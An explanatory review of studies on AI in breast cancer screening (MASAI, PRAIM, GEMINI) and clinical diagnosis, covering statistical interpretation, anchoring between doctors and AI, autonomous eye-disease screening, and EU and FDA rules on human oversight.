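The largest studies in which radiologists worked with AI on real patients are in breast screening. They usually compare this approach with double reading. In Norway and Germany the two readings are independent, whereas in the Swedish region of Skåne the second reader can see the first reader's decision. If either reader suspects cancer, colleagues usually discuss the examination at a consensus meeting, or a third reader decides (arbitration). In 2024, Norwegian radiologists discussed 7.2% of examinations at consensus meetings, recalled 3.2% of women and found cancer in 0.63% (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading*).

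The second reader finds few additional cancers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis that estimates the gain at 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. Services short of radiologists therefore look for examinations that don't need two readers. The four main ways to use AI differ in who makes the final decision.

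| Arrangement | What the software determines | Who can overrule whom |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting into single or double reading | How many radiologists read the examination | Radiologists can recall or clear any woman, whatever her score |
| Replacing one reader | One of the two opinions | People settle disagreements between the software and the radiologist |
| Clearing low-score cases | The final result for those women | Nobody can overrule the software, because nobody looks at the images |
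| Rechecking cleared cases | Which cases radiologists look at again | Radiologists can reject the warning, and the software cannot recall anyone |

The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations fit three of these arrangements better than the fourth, in which the software clears a woman by itself. Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, describe AI as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may overrule without giving a reason in the report, and a radiologist cannot do this when the software decides alone. They think AI is probably beneficial in mammography screening but say the best way to integrate it is unknown.

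### The MASAI trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a randomised trial, at four sites in southwest Sweden, of using AI to sort mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the image archive randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading after their mammograms were taken. In the AI group, Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

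Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also switch on marks around suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. The software flagged about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of them, overriding the software's strongest warning about 400 times.

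| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(The last three rows come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.)

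In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%), with nearly the same number of false alarms. Reading time probably fell by less than 44%, because the readings eliminated were second readings of low-score examinations, which tend to be quick to read.

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so differences in skill probably don't explain the result. But they knew which group they were reading, which could have affected how carefully they looked. All of them worked at one unit, with one brand of X-ray machine and a low recall rate by international standards, so other programmes may get different results.

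The trial also tested sorting, visible scores and marks together. Removing second readers would be expected to miss a few cancers, so the additional cancers found probably came from the scores and marks. A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite is consistent with this. In that study, two radiologists read every examination with AI support and found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women on ordinary mammograms, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years.

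Sánchez explains that reports of MASAI give different figures for the increase in detection because the trial has produced three analyses of different populations and outcomes. Among the first 80,000 women, the increase was 20%. The totals imply that detection among the remaining 26,000 or so was about 7.2 per 1,000 with AI and 4.6 without it, an increase of more than 50%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became better at using the software. However, detection in the control group fell from 5.1 to 4.6, which learning would not explain, and the numbers are so small that chance could account for the change.

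### Why the trial does not establish a 12% reduction in interval cancers

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The rates of 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 correspond to about 82 and 93 women. Their ratio, 0.88, is the source of headlines such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) also presents the reduction as an achievement of the trial.

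The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, including no difference. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 41% of such trials (p = 0.41).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, testing whether AI-supported reading was at worst slightly less effective than double reading. Lång and colleagues set the limit at a 20% increase in interval cancers, weighing these cancers against the reduction in workload. The upper end of the confidence interval is an 18% increase, so the result was within the limit, though not by much. To establish a reduction, the whole interval for the percentage change would have to lie below zero. By a standard calculation, a trial would need over a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

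*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, correctly calls the reduction non-significant. Some reports instead emphasise the fall in aggressive interval cancers. The largest such difference was in tumours other than the slow-growing "luminal A" type, with 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues present this comparison as descriptive only. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one trial in nine.

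The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it is not separate proof that AI prevented interval cancers. Only interval cancers count as missed here, so sensitivity was 338/420 (80.5%) in the AI group and 262/355 (73.8%) in the control group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the rise therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not those cancers would ever have harmed the women.

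### What the trial cannot say about deaths and overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime. She then has surgery or other treatment that she does not need. Doctors cannot tell which women have been overdiagnosed, because nobody knows what a treated tumour would have done without treatment.

Random assignment should have put similar numbers of women with tumours in both MASAI groups, but by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed about 420 women in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Without AI, doctors would have found some of the roughly 65 additional cancers at the next screening round or later, and might never have found others. Two years of follow-up are too short to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If both groups have the same screening from now on, the gap would close over the years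 if AI had led to earlier detection, and would last if it had led to overdiagnosis.

The types of cancer give only indirect evidence of whether finding more of them benefits patients. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 23 were in situ (not yet invasive) and 53 were invasive. Of the invasive cancers, 33 were grade 1, the least aggressive grade, though Hernström and colleagues find it reassuring that the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not rise. Most of the additional cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European position paper takes as a sign of real benefit. This is plausible, since early treatment of such tumours can prevent their spread, but a harmless tumour is also likely to be small and confined to the breast.

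The trial's listed outcomes do not include deaths from breast cancer. Fewer interval cancers or fewer advanced cancers in later rounds would make a reduction in deaths more likely, but so far the trial has established neither. At the first screening, both groups had almost the same number of cancers at stage 2 or above (73 and 76).

### PRAIM and radiologists' choice of cases

PRAIM, a much larger German study, analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Software from the company Vara labelled 57% of the examinations "normal" in the worklist, but two radiologists still read each of these and could recall the woman.

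For the most suspicious examinations, about 1.5% of the total, the software had a "safety net", a warning that appeared only after a radiologist judged the examination to be clear. It marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could change the assessment or reject the warning. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077. Of the women whose warnings were accepted, 204 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, which is probably too strong because each examination had a second reader who might have found some of them.

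The study did not assign women to groups at random. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and an examination entered the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. Some radiologists read the examinations labelled "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, "normal" examinations made up 59% of the AI group but 53% of the control group.

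Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations whose pair of readers often used both viewers. The weighting also balanced the share of "normal" labels.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

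The weighting more than doubled the difference in detection, to 17.6%, and turned a clearly higher recall rate into a slightly lower one, so the conclusions depend heavily on it. The weighting cannot remove bias within the two categories. For example, if radiologists switched to their usual viewer for the most suspicious of the examinations without a "normal" label, the study would underestimate the benefit of AI. A check with a simulated placebo in place of AI found a difference of only 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias remains possible.

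Overdiagnosis is a greater concern in this study than in MASAI. After weighting, in situ cancers of the milk ducts accounted for 0.6 of the one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The study has not yet reported data on interval cancers. Vara staff helped write the paper, although the team published its analysis code.

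### GEMINI and a second look at cleared cases

In GEMINI, the Aberdeen study by de Vries and colleagues, all 10,889 women had ordinary double reading by radiologists who could not see the output of the software, Mia. If the readers cleared a woman but Mia flagged her for recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her images with the suspicious areas outlined.

This happened 1,345 times. The senior readers recalled 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer, in addition to the 106 cancers that double reading had found. Each additional cancer took about 122 reviews and five recalls. Rechecking can only add to the cancers already found, so the main question is whether this effort is reasonable. It seems modest, since 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. The readers most often rejected a warning because the area had not changed since the previous mammogram, which Mia did not take into account.

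The 10.4% increase in detection is based on only 11 cancers, so the true figure could plausibly be half or almost twice as large. The team has no results yet on interval cancers. An IT error kept the images of 4,992 women (29%) from reaching the software, but their detection and recall rates were similar to those of the other women, so the error probably caused little bias.

The reduction in workload is less certain because it comes from a simulation. In the main arrangement, the software would replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman did not need recall, and senior readers would still recheck flagged cases. De Vries and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the number of readings by up to 31% if one person did each recheck. With two or three people, as in the live study, the reduction would be 25% or 19%. The simulation also uses first readings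 by people who knew that a colleague would read the same images. They might read differently if the software were the only other reader.

### How the workflows compare

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies with about a million examinations and compared each workflow with the programme's usual reading. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give confidence intervals.

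| Workflow | Studies | Cancers found | Recalls | First and second readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage (sorting or clearing) | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) | 19–63% fewer |
| Software replaces one reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) | 23–50% fewer |
| Marks shown to every reader | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) | No change |

The triage category, which looks best, combines two different arrangements. MASAI was the only one of the five studies in which a person read every examination, and its recall rate rose slightly. The 11% fall in recalls came from the other four, which were simulations on old examinations. In these, the software cleared some women without a person reading their scans. As Sossavi and colleagues note, the triage studies chose thresholds to preserve sensitivity, so the stable detection rate is partly a result of the design.

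In one of the simulations, by Lauritzen and colleagues in Denmark, the software cleared women with low scores, recalled those with extremely high scores, and left the rest to two radiologists. No radiologist could have corrected its decisions in the first two groups. Among 114,421 women, this approach would have reduced readings by 63% and recalls by 541, but it would have missed 12 of the 791 cancers that screening found.

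PRAIM's data allow a similar calculation. If the software had cleared every examination it labelled "normal", the AI group would have missed 20 of the 1,679 cancers its radiologists found. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. But the calculation counts only cancers that radiologists found, so it treats a "normal" label as correct even if both readers missed a tumour.

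When software replaces one reader, much of the work can move to arbitration. In an Australian simulation, arbitration rose from about 5% of examinations to 20%. However, in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists and the software read the same 55,581 examinations, one radiologist plus the software sent 21% fewer cases to consensus than two radiologists did, and found 261 cancers compared with 250.

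With Hovda and colleagues' deliberately generous times of one minute per reading and five minutes per consensus case, and an average of 2.5 radiologists at consensus, double reading 10,000 examinations with 5% sent to consensus takes 20,000 + 500 × 12.5 = 26,250 minutes. Replacing one reader and sending 20% to consensus takes 10,000 + 2,000 × 12.5 = 35,000 minutes, a third more. If a single arbiter instead spends five minutes on each consensus case, replacing one reader reduces the total from 22,500 to 20,000 minutes. That saves only 11%, compared with 50% when only first and second readings are counted.

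Some services drop arbitration and recall every woman flagged by either the radiologist or the software. In a German simulation of this rule, recalls among 17,884 women rose from 2,390 to as many as 4,551, with no additional cancers detected. This arrangement is poor because nobody can reject a false alarm before the woman is called back.

Even successfully replacing one reader with an algorithm would save only a small share of radiologists' time at breast centres, because they spend most of it on other work. Hovda and colleagues estimate that removing one of two readers across Norway would save 3.3 full-time positions out of 70.7, or about 4.5%. They count an hour of a radiologist's time for each recalled woman, so an increase in the recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would cancel the saving.

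Routine use of AI in Denmark has given better results than most of the simulations. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while recalls fell by about 20% and reading work by 33.5%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes during those years may have contributed.

### A low score is not a measure of certainty

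All three studies route examinations by a risk score. A low score does not reliably rule out cancer, because the software may give a low score to a tumour unlike any in its training data. One radiologist would then read the case instead of two under MASAI's rule, and none would read it under a rule that clears low-scoring examinations.

Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same Transpara version, in which only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at the previous screening. The other 55% would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule, although many of these tumours may have been invisible on the images or not yet present. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers in examinations that the software had labelled "normal".

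Eisemann and colleagues call the "normal" labels confident predictions, but the software assigns them by comparing a score between 0 and 1 with a threshold. A separate measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement within an ensemble of networks, could distinguish between examinations on the same side of the threshold. A screening service could send a low-scoring examination to two radiologists if the networks disagreed, although this would not help with a tumour that all of them miss.

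Routing by risk also gives some obvious cases more attention than they need. A large, unmistakable tumour scores 10 and gets two readers, while an ambiguous shadow that scores 7 gets one. In MASAI, that reader could still refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, which partly makes up for this.

### How the mix of cases affects readers

Sorting examinations by AI score changes what radiologists expect to see. If 88% of the cancers found in MASAI's AI group had a score of 10, in line with the earlier studies, about one in 13 women on the double-reading list had cancer, compared with one in 1,200 on the single-reading list. A radiologist who read 5,000 examinations a year from the single-reading list would find about four cancers.

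Hernström and colleagues wanted readers to know this. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms among low-risk women and miss fewer cancers among high-risk ones, and called the effect a "beneficial bias". The risk is that readers also become less careful with the low-risk list, where most women have no second reader to catch a mistake. Automation bias would add to this risk if a reader took the low score as a reason not to look closely.

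PRAIM offers a rough test, because radiologists in the control group read "normal" examinations without the AI viewer. They found 25 cancers in 107,164 such examinations (0.23 per 1,000), while radiologists in the AI group found 20 in 154,891 (0.13 per 1,000). The label may have made readers in the AI group less watchful. However, they recalled slightly more of these women than the control group did (12.3 against 10.8 per 1,000), which one would not expect from careless reading. With so few cancers and no random assignment, the difference may also be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their cases.

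Clearing the easy cases automatically would have a different effect, because cancer would be more common among the examinations left to read. In PRAIM, removing the "normal" examinations would have raised the share of women with a detectable cancer from 0.6% to 1.4%. Readers who see cancer more often may stay more alert, but they may also become more suspicious and recall more healthy women. They would also lose the quick, easy examinations between the difficult ones, which could make a session more tiring. Simulations cannot measure these effects on readers because they reuse decisions that radiologists made with the old mix of cases.

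MASAI's overall results show no sign of a harmful loss of vigilance, since sensitivity rose and specificity did not change. But a gain among high-risk women could hide a loss among low-risk women. The software never scored the control group's examinations, so the trial has no low-risk control group. Researchers could identify one by running the same version of Transpara on the stored images, then compare interval cancers among women with scores of 1 to 9 whose scans had one reader and those whose scans had two.

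## Sharing diagnosis and treatment decisions outside screening

A breast screening service takes the same four images of every woman and learns within a few years which women had cancer. A family doctor whose patient complains of tiredness must instead choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and many such patients recover without anyone learning what was wrong. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 12 million American adults, or about 5%, experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year.

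### Incomplete information and unsettled diagnoses

Most evaluations of diagnostic models use finished cases, in which a doctor has already examined the patient, chosen the tests and written down the findings that seemed to matter. This removes much of the diagnostic work and gives the model a hint, because the choice of findings reflects what the doctor suspected. In a consultation, the patient may mention the important symptom last, or only if asked. A model that diagnoses finished cases well may still choose questions poorly. In Yang and Wu's experiment, Qwen's diagnoses were no more accurate after its own questions than after random ones.

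Calibration is also harder to check, because doctors confirm the diagnosis in only some patients. Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk of cancer for each of 200 patients. Doctors biopsy the 80 who worry them most and find 24 cancers, or 30%, so the model seems to underestimate the risk. But if there are another 16 cancers among the 120 patients without a biopsy, the total is 40 in 200, which matches the model's 20%. Recalibrating the model on only the biopsied patients would then make its estimates worse. The hospital can detect the other 16 cancers only by following everyone for long enough.

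For some complaints, such as a headache that goes away, follow-up cannot settle the diagnosis, so researchers treat the judgement of a panel of physicians as the right answer. This is a weaker standard than a biopsy because the panel's members may share a mistake, and a model that correctly disagrees with them is then marked wrong.

### One risk and two reasonable choices

Even a perfectly calibrated risk does not determine the treatment. Suppose two women have had surgery for the same cancer, and a model correctly gives each a 12% risk of recurrence within ten years. Chemotherapy would prevent a third of recurrences, so it would lower each woman's risk by four percentage points, to 8%.

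The first woman would accept months of side effects for a reduction of two points or more. The second is a violinist, and the drugs can damage the nerves in her fingers. She would accept them only for a reduction of at least six points. If p is the risk without treatment, r the share of recurrences that treatment prevents, and d the smallest reduction the patient considers worthwhile, treatment makes sense when

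p × r > d, or p > d / r.

The value d / r is the treatment threshold.

| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without treatment | 12% | 12% |
| Reduction from treatment | 4 points | 4 points |
| Smallest worthwhile reduction | 2 points | 6 points |
| Treatment threshold | 6% | 18% |
| Choice | Chemotherapy | No chemotherapy |

Both choices are reasonable, and more accurate software would not make them the same. Calibration still matters, because if the true risk were 5%, chemotherapy would lower it by only 1.7 points, and the first woman would be accepting a treatment she would not want if she knew the true risk.

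Uncertainty about the risk matters to a woman's decision when the plausible range includes her threshold. A range of 9% to 15% lies between the two thresholds, so neither woman has a reason to reconsider. A range of 3% to 25% includes both, so another test on the tumour might change either decision.

Software that displays only "chemotherapy recommended" has already applied somebody's threshold. A threshold of 10% would suit the first woman but not the second, and neither would know that the advice depended on it. Chow's rule also depends on a judgement of how bad each outcome is, but here the patient's own view of the harms should set the threshold. The doctor has to ask for that view, and the patient's answer may depend on whether the doctor describes chemotherapy as preventing four recurrences per 100 women or as giving no benefit to 96 of them.

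The Brighter Side of News article *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a trial of decisions in which patients' preferences matter, such as whether to do a biopsy now or later for a patient who tends to miss appointments. The trial compared a chatbot alone, 46 doctors with the chatbot, and 46 doctors with only internet searches and medical references on five written cases. The doctors with the chatbot did about as well as the chatbot alone and better than the other doctors. However, physicians scored the answers against a list of good considerations, so an answer can earn points for mentioning the patient's wishes even if no one has found out what they are.

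### Whether the AI or the clinician should go first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders in which doctors and an AI could work on a case. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with a doctor. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

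In one group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google. They then gave the system the case and their answers, read its opinion, and kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the system could produce a table that compared its opinion with the physician's and included a critique of each diagnosis.

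| | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 146 | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 146 | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

(The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently the median.)

Both orders were clearly better than conventional resources. The difference between them was three percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.6, so the trial does not show which is better. Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference.

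Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which carry four of the 19 points for each case. The difference is about a third of a point per case. These answers would affect a patient most, but the comparison was one of several, and its interval (1.1 to 16) nearly includes zero.

The 75% is an imperfect baseline because no separate group worked without AI. It comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's second opinion. They knew they would get another try, which may have reduced their effort, and some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case again. After they saw the AI's opinion, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so about one in five of these changes was for the worse.

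The earlier trial, in which the ordinary GPT-4 chatbot barely helped physicians, used the same cases. Everett and colleagues attribute their better result to their collaborative design, since the AI alone scored about the same in both trials. But the physicians also differed, since 32% of those in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. A third group using the ordinary chatbot would have separated the effect of the design from that of experience.

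### Anchoring in both directions

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one meets. Everett and colleagues expected physicians to anchor on the AI's opinion, but they found signs in the transcripts that the AI also anchored on the physicians'. They compared the physician's and the AI's diagnoses in 29 cases where the AI had seen the physician's first and 29 where it had not. All three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The model had instructions to disregard the physician's answers when forming its own opinion.

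The 3% overlap is surprisingly low, because physicians in that group could read the AI's five diagnoses before writing their own three, and copying would have produced far more. This is evidence that they didn't simply adopt the list, although they may still have relied on the AI for the final diagnosis. A cleaner test of the model would be to give it the same case with and without a doctor's opinion and compare the two lists.

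An AI that anchors on the doctor's diagnosis catches fewer of the doctor's errors, because a second opinion catches errors only when it differs from the first. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and an AI is also wrong 20% of the time, independently of the doctor. The AI would be right in 16 of the 20 cases the doctor got wrong. If it repeated the doctor's diagnosis in half of all cases, it would be right in only eight. The doctor would also see agreement more often and become more confident without good reason.

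A hospital can avoid both kinds of anchoring by running the software on the patient's data alone and hiding the result until the clinician has recorded a diagnosis. This took slightly longer in the trial, where cases averaged 688 seconds with the AI second and 631 with it first. The difference was significant only after the team excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, which raised it to about a minute and a half per case. That is a reasonable delay if the second opinion is really independent.

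The software was less reliable than the planned workflow required. It left out the comparison table in 10% of the second-opinion cases. In one case it reported a fever although the patient's recorded temperature was 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and it corrected the error only when the physician objected.

### Language models with real patients

Written cases cannot show whether advice helps in a clinic, where clinicians are short of time and notes are incomplete. Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found only one randomised trial that compared physicians with and without a language model on open-ended diagnosis, and it used written cases. His search was selective and missed the trial by Everett and colleagues, but trials in actual care seem scarce.

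*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care chain in Nairobi. The tool used an OpenAI model to check the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Independent physicians who reviewed records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

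This study provides stronger evidence than any set of written cases, because the clinicians were treating their own patients. But the evidence comes from records, where a reviewer may mistake an omission for a clinical error, and the tool also prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. The study did not establish that more patients recovered. OpenAI took part in the study.

AI Consult gives a second opinion based only on the clinician's notes. If the clinician never asks about weight loss, the software can at best point out that the question is missing. The findings on anchoring also suggest that it may too readily agree with a wrong diagnosis in the notes.

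### The clinician decides and AI advises

Most hospitals that use diagnostic AI keep the final decision with a clinician. *Beyond autonomy* defends this arrangement and discusses AMIE, a conversational system from Google DeepMind that outperformed primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria in diagnostic conversations. Those conversations were typed, with unlimited time, no real patients and no responsibility for the outcome. A doctor can also examine the patient and find out what they want from treatment.

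The best trial evidence for AI as an adviser comes from colonoscopy. Software marks possible polyps on the live video, and the endoscopist decides what to remove. Sánchez cites a trial of 685 patients in which the share found to have at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) rose from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain was in small adenomas, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

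AI advice works well in endoscopy partly because it is easy to check. The endoscopist looks at the spot the AI marked and sees either a polyp or a fold of tissue. Checking a suggested diagnosis of a rare hormonal disease may take most of the work the advice was meant to save. A busy clinician will then either accept the diagnosis on trust or ignore it. This helps explain why clinicians with AI often do worse than the AI alone.

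### Separate roles for AI and clinicians

In Radiology Today, computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar says radiologists sometimes defer too much to AI and sometimes discount its valid findings. He and cardiologist Eric Topol therefore propose giving AI and radiologists separate roles. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one of their models, in which AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

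The case for dividing X-rays between an AI and radiologists is strongest when they are good at different things. Suppose 600 of 1,000 chest X-rays are simple and 400 are complex. The AI is wrong on 1% of the simple ones and 15% of the complex ones, and radiologists are wrong on 2% and 8%. Radiologists reading everything would make 12 + 32 = 44 errors. Giving the simple X-rays to the AI lowers the total to 6 + 32 = 38 and saves the radiologists 600 readings.

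The calculation assumes that somebody can tell simple X-rays from complex ones before reading them. Suppose 40 complex X-rays look simple and go to the AI, which gets half of them wrong because they are deceptive. The total is then 55 errors, with 6 on the simple cases, 20 on these 40 and about 29 on the other 360 complex cases. That is worse than using no AI, and no radiologist would see the 20 misread X-rays. Separating roles removes automation bias from the AI's cases, but it makes the system depend entirely on how well it identifies the cases the AI is likely to misread.

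Sorting is harder still outside radiology, because when a patient arrives with chest pain, clinicians don't yet know whether the case is simple or complex, and finding out may be most of the diagnosis. Rajpurkar and Topol do not claim that today's systems are ready to take over broadly. In the Radiological Society of North America article *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar says he expects the turning point to come when AI can competently manage the range of tasks that a senior resident handles, and adds, "We're not there yet." He also suggests that independent bodies certify such systems.

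### Scrutiny that depends on measured performance

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) favour matching the amount of human scrutiny to how well a system has performed. A doctor who must approve hundreds of outputs that are nearly always correct will soon approve them without much thought, and has less time for the outputs that need careful review. Checking a system closely where it often fails and lightly where it rarely does would use the same hours better.

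The amount of evidence required depends on how rare and how serious the errors are. If clinicians check 300 outputs and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 outputs without an error. A hospital can collect that many for a common blood test but not for a rare tumour, so clinicians would have to keep checking outputs for rare conditions closely.

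Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when an outside evaluation measured an AUC of only 0.63. Staff had not noticed the problem in routine use. Because performance also changes, a hospital using this approach would have to keep checking a random sample of outputs, even from a system with an excellent record, and start again after a major software update. The method works best where the right answer eventually becomes known. For complaints without a settled diagnosis, it would measure the system's agreement with the hospital's doctors.

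### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that detects this damage without a specialist reading the images. In its main trial of 900 people, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, according to Sánchez.

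A member of the clinic's staff photographs both eyes. The software checks whether the photographs are good enough and, if they are not, prompts the operator to take new ones. If those also fail, it gives no result (abstention because of data uncertainty), and the patient needs to see an eye specialist. With good photographs, a positive result leads to a referral and a negative one to another test in a year.

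Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 200 of whom have retinopathy. Forty of the 1,000, including ten with the disease, cannot be photographed well enough. If the trial's sensitivity and specificity hold for everyone else, the results would be as follows.

| | Retinopathy | No retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No result, referred | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Positive, referred | 166 | 72 | 238 |
| Negative | 24 | 698 | 722 |

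The specialist would see 278 people instead of 1,000, and 24 people with the disease would get a false "negative". If nobody made sure that the 40 people whose images the algorithm refused to grade saw a specialist, the number of missed patients could rise from 24 to 34. Studies that leave ungradable images out of the sensitivity calculation do not show this increase.

Autonomous software is easier to justify here than in most of medicine. It checks a standard photograph for one disease, which usually progresses slowly enough for a later test to catch a missed case, and a specialist can take over when the software gives no result. Without it, some patients may not be examined. If only 60% of the 200 patients would keep a specialist appointment, even a perfect specialist would find just 120 of them.

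Checking image quality does not protect against model uncertainty. A sharp photograph of an eye with a different disease can pass the check and get a negative result, because the software tests only for diabetic retinopathy. Patients need to know that the test does not replace a full eye examination.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Oversight has to suit the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy, so the article does not require a doctor to review every retinal photograph.

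Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, even physicians trained in AI did much worse with faulty advice than with sound advice. A provider could meet the wording of Article 14 with a warning in the manual. Designs that require clinicians to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's would probably do more, but the article does not prescribe them.

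These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The law firm Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties' start date for AI in medical devices to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that this date will not move even if technical standards are late. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that the later date applies to devices that need an outside body's assessment under EU device law.

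Many products may be exempt from the duties for years after that. According to Legal 500, a system already on the market before the start date falls under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, and the test applies to each type and model. A hospital could buy a diagnostic program in 2029 that does not have to meet Article 14 if an essentially unchanged version was on sale in July 2028. A separate rule covers systems intended for public authorities.

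The final duties may also overlap less with device law than those in the original Act. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing device rules already give equal or better protection, so that certain AI Act requirements can be limited. A December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

### Decision support that a clinician can review

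Under American law, the first question is whether software is a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that software must meet to fall outside that category. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, reports and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing it, and it must let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation.

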